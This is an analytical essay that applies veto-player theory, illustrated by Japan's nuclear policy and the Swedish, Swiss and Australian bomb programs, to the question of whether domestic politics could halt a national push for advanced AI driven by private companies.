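# Whether domestic political veto points could halt a national push for advanced AI

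## What is a veto point, and what does it protect?

During the Cold War, Sweden, Switzerland and Australia were democracies that could have built nuclear weapons. Each worked towards a bomb, or the option of one, and gave it up while facing domestic political opposition. Companies and governments are now putting very large sums into artificial intelligence (AI), and people who worry about where that leads ask whether the same kind of politics could stop it. Political scientists have a theory of when domestic politics can stop a project, which considers who has to agree before a policy can change and, equally, what happens while they fail to agree.

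A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A data center is a building full of computers, and the industry measures AI data centers by the electricity they draw, in megawatts or gigawatts. A national push is a country's drive to build the most capable AI, whether the state runs it or supports companies that do.

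Halting a national push means ending the development of more capable AI in that country. Much successful opposition would fall short of this. A lawsuit that holds up a data center for a year delays the push, and a tax on electricity makes it more expensive. If a county refuses a building permit, the developer may just move to the next county or abroad. People can have good reasons to want any of these outcomes, and a long enough delay may be worthwhile in itself, but development continues.

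### Players, points and defaults

The political scientist George Tsebelis largely developed the theory of veto players. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he defined a veto player as a person or body that has to agree before the status quo can change. In Greece, only the parliament has to agree to change a law. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president all have to agree, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president. Where a fixed coalition of parties governs, each party whose votes the majority needs is also a veto player.

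A veto point is a stage at which a project can be blocked, such as a parliamentary vote, a permit or a court ruling. Immergut (2010), who studies how political institutions shape welfare states, argues that a veto point blocks nothing unless opponents use it. A project can therefore go ahead in a country with many veto points if nobody with access to them objects.

The default is what happens if nobody reaches a new decision. Political scientists usually call this the "status quo", though Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, concedes in a footnote that "default outcome" would be more exact. The difference matters for AI because "status quo" suggests that things stay as they are, whereas models keep getting more capable if nobody decides anything about AI.

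Tsebelis's main result is that changing the default gets harder as there are more veto players and as their preferences move further apart. The European Union roughly illustrates this. Its member governments used to decide by unanimity in the Council of Ministers, which made each a veto player. The Single European Act, in force from 1987, let them decide by qualified majority, and within five years they had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market.

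But American evidence seems to contradict the theory. The political scientist David Mayhew counted significant federal laws and found about as many under divided government as when one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency. Tsebelis replies that it takes three-fifths of the Senate to end a filibuster, a senator's refusal to let a bill come to a vote, so big bills need votes from both parties whoever is in power. This explanation is plausible, but it shows that the theory's predictions depend on an accurate count of veto players, and it is easy to find an overlooked one after a prediction fails.

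### The same players with a different starting point

Suppose three players must all agree on how much effort a country puts into a program, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (all it can manage). Their preferred levels are 2, 5 and 8. Each player prefers proposals closer to its own level and accepts only those it likes better than the default.

If the default is 0, meaning no program, each player accepts any outcome closer to what it wants than 0 is. The player who wants 2 accepts anything between 0 and 4, the player who wants 5 accepts anything between 0 and 10, and the player who wants 8 accepts anything above 0. An outcome can pass only if all three accept it, so nothing above 4 can pass, however strongly the third player wants more.

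If the default is 8, the first player favors any cut, and the second favors any cut that leaves the program above 2. The third already has what it wants, so it blocks every cut and the program stays at 8.

| Default | Player wanting 2 accepts | Player wanting 5 accepts | Player wanting 8 accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | between 0 and 4 | between 0 and 10 | anything above 0 | between 0 and 4 |
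| 5 | anything below 5 | nothing | anything above 5 | nothing |
| 8 | anything below 8 | between 2 and 8 | nothing | nothing |
| 10 | anything below 10 | between 0 and 10 | between 6 and 10 | between 6 and 10 |

So the same three players can block a large program or protect one, depending on the default. They cannot agree to change any default from 2 to 8, because a move in either direction makes at least one of them worse off. A default of 10 is more than even the third player wants, so they could agree to a cut, but not to 6 or below.

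Tsebelis makes the same point about public debt. Having many veto players keeps deficits high in countries used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in countries used to low ones, such as Switzerland or Germany. Whether veto players are a good thing therefore depends on the status quo, and anyone who likes the status quo should like them. Tsebelis calls this a tautology and says he is surprised by how often people ignore it.

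The example also shows the effect of players being "further apart". If the three players were closer together, at 4, 5 and 6, they could agree on a program of nearly 8 when starting from nothing, and could cut a program of 8 to just above 4. Counting players can also mislead. In the original example, the player who wants 5 makes no difference in any row of the table, because it accepts any change that the players at 2 and 8 both accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Adding a fourth player who wanted 1 would lower the ceiling from 4 to 2 when the default is 0.

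The right to make the proposal also matters when there is some change that every player would accept. With a default of 0, the first player would propose a program of 2, while the third could propose one of just under 4 and the others would accept it. With a default of 8, the right is worthless because no proposal would pass. These examples leave out bargains in which a player accepts something it dislikes in return for money or a favor elsewhere. Tsebelis sets such payments aside, but they are common in real politics, so real vetoes are easier to overcome than the ones in these examples.

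A bomb program starts from nothing, and founding it, funding it and finding a site each require approval. AI development is already well under way at private companies, so approval is needed to halt it rather than to start it.

Private business has benefited from the status quo before. In *Political Arenas*, Immergut (1990) compared attempts in France, Switzerland and Sweden to introduce national health insurance and control doctors' incomes. Doctors in private practice opposed the controls in all three countries, so their opposition cannot explain why the results differed so much. How well they were organized cannot explain it either. Swedish doctors lost the most, even though well over 90 percent of them belonged to a single association, while French doctors were split among several unions and many joined none.

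Immergut's explanation is that the French and Swiss doctors had veto points and the Swedish doctors mostly had none. France's parliament under the Fourth Republic, which ended in 1958, accomplished very little, which suited doctors who wanted the state to do nothing. Swiss voters rejected national health insurance in referendums. Other groups with their own grievances often did the blocking for the doctors. The doctors never won a political victory by striking. An AI company that wants the state to leave it alone would be in much the same position as the French and Swiss doctors, and the more veto points its country has, the safer it would be from a law it dislikes.

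### Why Japan neither built a bomb nor left nuclear power

Hymans (2011) applied these ideas to Japan in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation*. Earlier research on the spread of nuclear weapons had made almost no use of them. Most of it tried to establish what a country's leaders, officials or business interests wanted, whereas Hymans asked how many of them would have to agree at the same time.

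The argument assumes that more veto players make policy more rigid, other things being equal. Veto players have to be counted separately for each policy area, because a prime minister who dominates tax policy may be weak on reactors. The count also has to include ministries and private companies that can block a decision in practice, whereas Tsebelis mostly counts parliaments, presidents and parties. Finally, the argument assumes that veto players tend to entrench themselves once established, so their number grows and seldom shrinks.

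Most countries began their nuclear programs with very few veto points. They copied the wartime Manhattan Project, in which a small, secretive organization answered to the top leader. Even democracies that didn't want a bomb did this. India kept the arrangement, so in 1998 its newly elected prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, could decide alone and in secret to add nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal.

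Japan was meant to work the same way. Yasuhiro Nakasone, a conservative politician whose party held the balance of power in parliament in 1954, pushed through an Atomic Energy Commission. The prime minister appointed its members, and a government agency and a research institute sat beneath it. Hymans thinks Nakasone wanted, at the least, a structure that a later prime minister could quickly turn towards weapons.

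The design began to fail almost at once. The commission's first chairman, the newspaper owner Matsutaro Shoriki, brought in the private electricity companies as partners in 1956. Factions of the new ruling party, the Liberal Democratic Party, bargained over cabinet posts, so the commission's later chairmen owed the prime minister little. The commission's founding law required it to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy. The founders had included that requirement to reassure the public, but a commission with some independence could take it seriously. Hiromi Arisawa, one of its original members, told the newspaper *Asahi* in 1972 that people had repeatedly pressed the commission to permit basic research on a bomb and that he had "always refused."

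That made three veto players: the prime minister, the commission and industry. In 1968 the electricity companies, with the Ministry of Finance's support, won the right to own their spent fuel and the plutonium in it. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry became the fourth veto player in 1978, when it took over the licensing of nuclear plants from an agency discredited by a radiation leak aboard a nuclear-powered ship. By the mid-1990s the governors of Japan's prefectures were refusing sites for new plants, which made them the fifth. Deregulation then divided the electricity companies from the firms that built their reactors, and each group became a separate veto player, bringing the total to six in the 2000s. This count comes from Hymans's *Nuclear Policy Gridlock in Japan*, a policy brief International Security published in November 2011. Nakasone did become prime minister, from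 1982 to 1987, but made no significant effort to change the policy.

Foreign analysts often cite Japan's plutonium as a sign that the country is keeping a bomb within reach. By Hymans's count, Japan had about 35 tons of it, separated and ready for use as fuel, at the end of 2009. Private companies owned most of that, and some 24 tons was stored in Britain and France. Only about 2 tons was both inside Japan and held by a state body, and three of that body's nine directors came from the electricity companies. Two tons is still enough for many bombs, but a prime minister who wanted to build them would first have needed several other people to agree.

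The same groups also obstructed anyone who wanted to leave nuclear energy. By the 2000s the electricity companies doubted that turning spent fuel into new plutonium fuel was worth the money. But the governors had agreed only to store spent fuel temporarily at the reactor sites, and would not accept a permanent disposal site. If the companies gave up on reprocessing, the spent fuel would become waste with nowhere to go, which could threaten the ordinary reactors as well. So the companies stayed in the program despite their doubts. Governors could keep new plants out of their own prefectures, but when three of them called for a national pause, the players in Tokyo ignored them.

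After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan declared in a July 14 speech that Japan should wean itself off nuclear power. The idea had wide public support, but the other veto players blocked it within hours, and Kan had to explain that it was a personal opinion.

Kan's failure to end nuclear power is better evidence for the theory than Japan's decision not to build a bomb. Even a prime minister facing no veto points might not have built one, because the public opposed it, the United States offered protection, and Japan had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976. Kan clearly wanted to end nuclear power and could not, even as prime minister. The history also fits Tsebelis's point about the distance between veto players' preferences better than it fits a simple count of veto players. Until the late 1980s Japan built reactors at a good pace with four veto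 players in place, because all four wanted reactors.

Hymans concluded that Japan could not easily build a bomb or leave nuclear energy, and fifteen years later it has done neither. But there was more disruption along the way than the theory would suggest. Duffield (2015) recounts in *Japanese Energy Policy after Fukushima Daiichi* that the accident led to the loss or eventual shutdown of all of the country's nuclear generating capacity. The reactors stopped even though Kan's attempt to exit nuclear energy had failed. One likely reason is that an idle reactor needs approvals to restart, whereas a running one keeps running unless someone intervenes. Governors who could never have forced a national exit could therefore withhold their approval and keep reactors idle.

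National policy also changed more than one would expect in a system as rigid as the one Hymans described. In 2012, a Democratic Party of Japan government began a strategy to phase out nuclear power, and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's cabinet broke with it on April 11, 2014, according to Takao. In June 2026, Japan restarted another reactor while running out of room for spent fuel, the Associated Press reported in *Japan reactor restart sparks fresh fears over nuclear waste storage* (2026). The waste problem that kept the old policy in place remains.

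The other half of the policy is under more open pressure. Japan's Three Non-Nuclear Principles forbid possessing nuclear weapons, producing them or letting anyone bring them into the country. According to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of a Japanese newspaper report, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament in October 2026 that the government still upheld the principles but that their wording in the national security documents, which it plans to revise by the end of the year, was open to discussion. Building a bomb would require far more agreements than rewording a strategy document. Either the electricity companies would have to give up their plutonium or the board overseeing the state's own small stock would have to release it, and a governor would have to accept the plant.

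## How much did domestic politics matter in ending the bomb programs?

No Japanese prime minister ever ordered a bomb, so we can't tell from Japan whether domestic opponents would have stopped one. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia come closer to a test, because officials in each spent more than a decade working on nuclear weapons or trying to obtain them. But all three also faced obstacles from abroad, mostly American, and historians disagree about how much domestic politics contributed to ending the programs.

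### Sweden had most of the pieces

On August 17, 1945, eight days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Swedish military asked its new defense research agency, FOA, what it could find out about the atomic bomb. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) traces the resulting program through FOA's declassified files. Sweden also wanted civilian nuclear power, and in 1947 it founded a state-controlled company, AB Atomenergi, to develop it. Under a 1949 agreement, FOA would run the weapons research, while Atomenergi would build reactors and a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) explains that the civilian program could then easily supply a bomb program if parliament ever voted for one.

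The plan depended on the type of reactor. Sweden chose a reactor that uses heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, because it could run on natural uranium, and Sweden had plenty of that in its shale. A reactor that uses ordinary water would have needed imported enriched uranium, and its used fuel would have been a poorer source of bomb material.

In 1955 FOA concluded that Sweden could build a bomb once it had the plutonium, about 6 kilograms for each weapon. The resulting plan was for 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invasion. In 1962 a military study group put the cost at between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, depending on the reactor and on whether aircraft, missiles or submarines carried the weapons. Spread over 1965 to 1975, that was about 5 percent of the defense budget, and the group thought Sweden could afford it without cutting other weapons much.

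But Sweden never had enough plutonium for a bomb. FOA used about 0.7 kilograms over the whole program, less than an eighth of what one bomb required. The government refused to fund further preparations in its 1966 budget, and Jonter treats this as the real end of the plans. On August 19, 1968, Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it ratified the treaty in January 1970. When it signed, it still had no reprocessing plant, too little heavy water, and no aircraft fully adapted to carry the bomb.

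These gaps probably don't explain why Sweden stopped. Norway, Sweden's intended supplier of heavy water, agreed in 1959 to sell some to Israel, which used it in the reactor that supplied its own bomb program. Swedish planners estimated in 1961 that a reprocessing plant would take four years to build, and Atomenergi later bought land for one. Sweden lacked these things largely because nobody had authorized them. *Atomic Bombast* (Cole 1996) also concluded that politics, not a lack of technology, ended the program.

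### Weapons work under another name

In 1958 FOA drew up two research programs for parliament to choose between. One, for designing a nuclear device, needed 395 people and about 120 million kronor up to 1965. The other, for "protection research" into defending Sweden against other countries' bombs, needed 283 people and about 100 million. The governing Social Democrats were split over the bomb and wanted to postpone the decision, so the government recommended protection research. Parliament approved it in July. Research aimed directly at designing a weapon would need another vote.

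The two programs had a lot in common, as their similar budgets suggest. Planning a defense against nuclear weapons requires knowing how powerful they are and how an enemy might deliver them, which takes some knowledge of their design. The protection program even included making plutonium, though not of weapons grade.

In May 1960 the Swedish government tried to set clearer limits on FOA's work by forbidding it to do research "directed towards producing basic technical and economic information" for making and testing nuclear weapons. But FOA had already asked Atomenergi to study how Sweden could produce weapons-grade plutonium, and that spring and summer the company delivered detailed reports, with costs and staffing. The rule also arguably did not bind the Supreme Commander, the head of the armed forces, who could commission his own studies and have FOA's scientists contribute to them. The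 scientists could then use what they had learned from protection research to help plan a Swedish bomb.

From fiscal year 1962/63 on, the government left the ban out of its instructions. Jonter suspects that the government needed broader research to keep the option of a bomb open, and feared that parliament would say no if asked.

Swedes later argued about whether this amounted to deceit. In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson alleged that a small circle of ministers, officers and scientists had pushed through a bomb program without parliament's knowledge. A government inquiry led by Olof Forssberg, a Defense Department lawyer, concluded in 1987 that FOA had always kept within the rules. Jonter thinks Larsson exaggerated, because parliament had never banned every kind of preparation and its defense committee was entitled to see the secret papers. But he also finds that FOA overstepped the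 limit a few times between 1958 and 1962. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who read Jonter's draft, disagreed with that finding.

Whoever is right about the wording, a limit based on the purpose of research was easy to get around, since the same calculation can serve either purpose. In 1965 military planners wanted to start designing facilities and to store heavy water and uranium before any decision, at an estimated cost of 50 million kronor. Unlike the research, such a stockpile could hardly pass for civil defense. FOA asked for 6 million kronor for research to support the new approach, and the government granted 3 million for other kinds of defense research.

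### Switzerland's program stayed mostly on paper

The Swiss government, the seven-member Federal Council, appointed a Study Commission for Nuclear Energy on June 8, 1946. The military minister, Karl Kobelt, assured parliament that Switzerland was not planning nuclear weapons. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), by the government's own historian, calls his assurance "a rather liberal interpretation" of the commission's secret instructions.

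On July 11, 1958, the Swiss Federal Council publicly said that the army should have the most effective weapons available, including nuclear ones, but it was more cautious in private. That October, Rudolf Bindschedler, a senior legal official, told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer keep their monopoly. In 1960 the chief of the general staff, Jakob Annasohn, proposed asking all three countries whether they would sell Switzerland nuclear weapons. The council refused and ruled that nobody could make such inquiries without its permission.

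Swiss voters rejected proposals to restrict nuclear arms in 1962 and 1963, and planning picked up. A 58-page report of November 15, 1963, examined whether Switzerland could make its own weapons. Planners then estimated the cost at 720 million francs over 35 years using uranium, or 2.1 billion over 27 years using plutonium. By the following spring they had in mind an initial 50 bombs and were looking into test explosions in underground caverns. Annasohn asked for 20 million francs over three years to look for uranium and to study centrifuges and weapon design. In June 1964, during a scandal over the cost of Mirage fighter jets, the council agreed to pay for one specialist.

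Switzerland had little to show for its efforts beyond a heavy-water research reactor and five and a half tons of natural uranium, stored at a gunpowder factory in Wimmis. A military committee later discussed several times how Switzerland might acquire uranium, apparently unaware of this stock, even though a magazine had reported it in 1958.

Switzerland signed the treaty on November 27, 1969, and ratified it on March 9, 1977. The committee went on studying, on a tiny budget, how to keep the country within reach of a bomb, until it asked to be dissolved in 1988.

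### Australia tried to buy first

Australia first tried to buy finished weapons from Britain. Walsh (1997), in *Surprise Down Under*, found the story in newly declassified government papers. Athol Townley, the air minister, proposed nuclear bombs for the air force in 1956, and the government's Defence Committee agreed that November. Prime Minister Robert Menzies raised the idea with the British but told them in January 1958 that he had "considerable personal doubts" about it. Frederick Scherger, the head of the air force, kept pursuing his own contacts in London. In April Menzies had his defense minister forbid the military chiefs to discuss the subject with Britain without approval.

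The British were keener to help than the Australians realized. Three ministries in London favored helping, partly because Australia would need bombers to carry the bombs and might buy those from Britain as well. In June 1961 Menzies's cabinet went further and asked Britain to recognize an obligation to provide nuclear weapons if Australia ever needed them, in return for Australian support for a ban on nuclear testing. Then the Soviet Union resumed testing in September, the ban looked unlikely, and Menzies dropped the matter. In 1963 Australia ordered American F-111 aircraft, which could carry nuclear weapons, but it had no nuclear weapons for them.

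China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, turned attention in Australia to building a bomb domestically, and a year later the cabinet ordered a study of the option. John Gorton, who became prime minister in January 1968, wanted the bomb much more than former prime minister Robert Menzies had. *Isotopes and Identity* (Hymans 2000) reports that officials estimated A$144 million would pay for a power reactor and research program that could yield enough plutonium for 30 bombs a year within seven to ten years. Gorton backed a power reactor at Jervis Bay that could have produced both electricity and plutonium for weapons. His successor shelved it, and Australia never had more than two small research reactors.

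*Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1945–1974* (Reynolds and Lee, 2013) documents a long fight inside the Australian government over the treaty. The Department of External Affairs wanted to sign early, while other agencies wanted to keep the nuclear option. Gorton's government reluctantly agreed to sign in February 1970, just before the treaty came into force. Signing before that date meant Australia would not be bound until it ratified the treaty, and Gorton stressed that he had not decided to ratify.

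Australia's effort continued after it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1971 and early 1972, an Australian team made three visits to a French enrichment plant that supplied France's military. Philip Baxter, head of the Australian Atomic Energy Commission, made notes on how many bombs such a plant could supply. The Labor Party won the December 1972 election and ratified the treaty the next month.

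| | Sweden | Switzerland | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort began | 1945 | 1945–46 | 1956 |
| Furthest point reached | design research, a uranium plant and heavy-water reactors | feasibility and cost studies, a uranium reserve | talks with Britain, cost studies, plans for a reactor |
| Still missing | reprocessing plant, enough heavy water, a finished carrier | nearly all of the production chain | nearly all of the production chain |
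| Signed the treaty | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 |
| Ratified it | 1970 | 1977 | 1973 |

### Pressure from outside

The United States decided in 1960 to oppose a Swedish bomb. It had also begun selling enriched uranium cheaply, on condition that buyers did not use it for weapons. Swedish planners wondered whether the low price was a trick. In January 1963 Jan Rydberg, who had run FOA's nuclear chemistry section, asked Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, about this. Seaborg denied any political motive, asked whether Sweden was planning a bomb, and made clear that the United States would take an extremely negative view of one. Jonter left open in 2001 whether the price cut had a political motive, but by 2019 described it as a policy for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

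Deliberate or not, the low price of American fuel separated Sweden's civilian and military plans. Atomenergi's next reactor, Marviken, was supposed to run on natural uranium, and military planners had expected to get plutonium from it. Using American fuel would save money but bring American inspectors. By 1965 civilian nuclear power was developing without regard to military needs, and a bomb would have required a separate reactor.

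This outside pressure worked partly by giving domestic opponents more to block. As long as the military could rely on civilian reactors, it needed few large approvals of its own. Once it needed a separate reactor, with its own heavy water and reprocessing plant, it had to ask for the money openly, when public opinion had already turned against the bomb. So it makes little sense to treat fuel prices and parliament as independent causes.

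American protection is a more doubtful explanation. A 1960 US National Security Council paper envisaged helping Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or United Nations response. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government about this. But Swedish commanders seem to have come to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden, which made it easier for them and the pro-bomb Conservative Party to give up the plans.

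The Swiss had made their decision depend on events abroad. France tested a bomb in February 1960, ending the three-power monopoly, and China followed in 1964. By Bindschedler's reasoning, these tests should have made the question urgent. Instead, a 1966 Swiss defense paper stated that only a further spread of nuclear weapons would force a decision. The government kept moving its threshold, which looks more like reluctance than a response to danger. Stussi-Lauterburg, however, thinks that uncertainty about whether West Germany would get the bomb slowed the Swiss down, and the treaty made a German bomb less likely.

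Outside pressure explains less about Australia's decision than about the other countries'. American restrictions on sharing nuclear secrets made Britain cautious in 1958. But Hymans finds that President Richard Nixon did not press Gorton hard to sign the treaty, even though Australian ministers who favored signing privately asked Nixon to step in. Japan's signature a week before Gorton's announcement may have mattered more, since Walsh thinks it helped the treaty's supporters argue that Australia was becoming isolated.

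### How the historians divide the credit

Jonter attributes Sweden's decision to give up the bomb to public opposition, the conflict between civilian and military nuclear plans, and American policy. He also finds it hard to imagine Sweden doing so without the "skillful management" of Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969. Erlander favored a bomb at first but began to have doubts around 1957. Cole puts more weight on money and strategy. Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons at once, and its leaders came to think that a bomb would make the country a target.

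The political scientist T. V. Paul, in *Power versus Prudence* (2000), explains the Swiss case mainly by security. He argues that Switzerland wanted nuclear weapons when its surroundings seemed dangerous and lost interest as the danger eased. The danger did ease somewhat, and the general timing fits, but this explanation leaves out a change in what Swiss society thought neutrality required. In 1958 the government presented nuclear weapons as a way to protect Swiss neutrality. A decade later it was preparing to renounce them and saw no need to give up neutrality as well. Stussi-Lauterburg adds two more domestic causes, scarce money and a long tradition of getting democratic approval for big decisions.

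Walsh has good evidence against a purely security-based explanation of Australia's nuclear decisions. The country tried hardest to buy nuclear weapons between 1956 and 1961, when it was at its safest. It gave up the option in 1973, after China had acquired the bomb, Britain had pulled back from Asia and the United States was leaving Vietnam. Walsh instead sees a contest within the government that set the military and the Atomic Energy Commission against External Affairs and the Treasury, with changes of prime minister deciding which side prevailed.

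Hymans disputes much of this. He argues that Menzies wanted a firmer British guarantee, not a bomb under Australian control. The cabinet's 1961 request came one week after the military chiefs warned that China might test a bomb by the end of the year, so fear of China explains its timing better than pressure from officials does. Hymans also doubts that the Atomic Energy Commission had a single interest. When Baxter favored the reactor best suited to making plutonium, one of his commissioners, Maurice Timbs, objected in writing that it did not deserve its place on the shortlist. Hymans thinks that leaders' ideas about their country mattered most. Menzies and Gorton both feared communist Asia, but only Gorton believed that Australia could defend itself alone.

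Hymans is more convincing about motives, but both accounts allow that vetoes could have mattered. Menzies never seriously wanted an Australian-controlled bomb, so nobody had to stop him. Gorton did want one, and his is the clearest case in these three countries of domestic opponents blocking a leader who wanted the bomb. Opponents in his own cabinet obstructed him on the treaty, the reactor was still awaiting a final decision when his party removed him in March 1971, and the next two governments dismantled what he had started.

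### Democracies that built the bomb

The United States, Britain, France and India all had legislatures, parties and budgets that opponents might have used against the bomb, but their leaders mostly kept likely opponents from taking part in the decisions.

The US Congress paid for the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, though most of its members did not know what the money was for. Even Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. At a secret meeting in January 1947, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee and five other ministers, rather than the full cabinet, decided to build a bomb. Attlee left out Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, the two economic ministers who had objected to the cost of nuclear plans a few months earlier. Parliament heard of the decision only in a brief answer to a question in 1948.

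France is the most useful comparison with Sweden. Its Fourth Republic had weak, short-lived governments and a parliament that could easily block their proposals, including the controls on doctors' incomes. Like Sweden, it spent years officially undecided about the bomb. But in 1952 the French parliament had approved a plan for plutonium-producing reactors, presented as a civilian project, and France went on to build a reprocessing plant at Marcoule. In April 1958, as his government was falling, Félix Gaillard could therefore order preparations for a test, and France exploded its first bomb less than two years later. Delay helped the bomb's supporters in France, whereas it helped opponents in Sweden because Sweden was not accumulating plutonium while it waited.

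In India, Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 nuclear test after consulting a handful of advisers and scientists, without a decision by the full cabinet.

These cases suggest that secrecy can keep domestic veto players from intervening, but it is not enough to produce a bomb. Swiss planners worked in secret, and most Australians did not learn until the 1990s what their government had asked of Britain. Neither country built a bomb, mainly because its leaders were lukewarm. In Sweden, the bomb's supporters gave up secrecy themselves when the Supreme Commander publicly called for nuclear weapons in 1954. The debate he started soon gave opponents a chance to intervene.

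The comparison has other weaknesses. The United States, Britain and France were much larger than Sweden, Switzerland or Australia, and had committed to building the bomb well before the treaty existed. India never signed it. Any of these differences might explain the outcomes just as well as secrecy does.

The choice of Sweden, Switzerland and Australia also creates a selection problem, because they were chosen for having stopped. Most countries that could have built a bomb did not. Jonter, drawing on the political scientist Stephen Meyer, reports that by 1982, 35 countries were capable of starting a weapons program, but fewer than ten had built a nuclear device. Canada, Italy and the Netherlands were among those that held back. If restraint was normal, then a country's restraint is by itself weak evidence of how strong its domestic opposition was. Particular decisions, such as the Swedish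 budget of 1966 or Gorton's struggle with his cabinet, are better evidence because they show who wanted to go ahead and who refused.

Those decisions show that opponents could stop a program while its most important parts were unbuilt and still needed public money. We can't tell from them whether the same opponents would have won without foreign help, or against a program already running at full speed. All three countries also relied to some degree on the United States or Britain for protection or technology, which gave outsiders some influence over them. An American push for advanced AI would not face similar pressure from a more powerful ally.

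## What is there to veto when private companies do the building?

Opponents of the Swedish bomb could fight particular budget requests, because the state had to pay for each stage of the program. The American federal budget contains no equivalent request for the next frontier model, because private companies decide to train these models and pay for them with their own profits, investors' money and borrowing.

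### Who decides and who pays

Training a frontier model means running a huge amount of data through many thousands of specialized chips, often for months. A company's managers decide when to train and how much compute to use, and its board approves the largest spending. Unlike the owner of a nuclear reactor, the company doesn't need a license to start.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has unusually complicated rules about who gets the final say. They appear in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. A trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other matters, the seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees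 together can overrule the trust.

So Anthropic has its own veto players, who could stop its work but not its competitors' work. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes, and at OpenAI, a 2025 restructuring gave a nonprofit foundation the right to appoint the board.

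Most of the money goes to data centers and the computers inside them. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the four largest spenders' capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. In January they planned to spend about $640 billion that year, and by October they had raised that to at least $720 billion.

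| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026, as of October |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter. But AI explains most of the growth, and all four companies expect to spend more in 2027.

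A large share of the money goes to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data center sales made up $107.6 billion of that revenue. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of those sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

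Anthropic is much smaller than these companies but has made spending commitments on a similar scale. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The updated filing of November 2 also disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Only $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It can comfortably pay for the next year, but paying for the rest depends on growth that a halt would probably prevent.

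### Why one cancellation would not be enough

Suppose Anthropic's board did vote to stop. The cloud companies could rent its computers to someone else, its researchers could take jobs with competitors, and its customers could buy from OpenAI or Google. If the federal government canceled all its AI contracts instead, the AI companies would lose a customer but keep the rest of their income.

Stopping the construction of data centers would affect every developer, but slowly. Google told investors that about 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centers, which last between seven and forty years. A developer that could never open another building could therefore keep training new models in the ones it has, although it would have to choose between training and serving customers,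 and progress would probably slow.

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also signed contracts that together commit them to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). Meta's share is more than $800 billion, slightly less than half of which is rent on data centers it does not yet occupy, payable over as long as 30 years. A company with such a lease loses money if it leaves the building empty, so it has a reason to oppose a halt even if its managers come to doubt AI.

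Many other people would lose money too. When Sweden gave up the bomb, the direct losers were mainly some officers and a few hundred researchers. A halt to AI would hurt anyone who owns technology shares, including millions of Americans through their retirement accounts. Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390 billion and would have far less use for what it had ordered. Construction workers would lose jobs, and towns that had counted on taxing data centers would lose revenue. People abroad would lose as well. South Korea's exports more than doubled in a year to a record $121.64 billion in November 2026, and computer chips accounted for much of the increase, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

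If development halted, customers could still use the existing models, so a law firm that relies on Claude could keep it. Most of the immediate loss would fall on investors and suppliers, who have paid for growth that hasn't happened yet. They are also well organized and can afford lobbyists, which makes them more formidable opponents than one would expect from their numbers.

### What the companies need from public authorities

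Private money does not make the companies independent of government. They need several things that public authorities can refuse or take away.

| What the companies need | Who can withhold it | Likely effect of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and electricity | towns, counties, states, utilities and their regulators | blocks or moves new data centers, while existing ones keep running |
| Chips and permission to trade in them | the president, the Commerce Department, Congress, and the governments of chip-making countries | cuts off new hardware, or foreign customers |
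| Government contracts | federal agencies, especially the military | costs the companies revenue and perhaps reputation |
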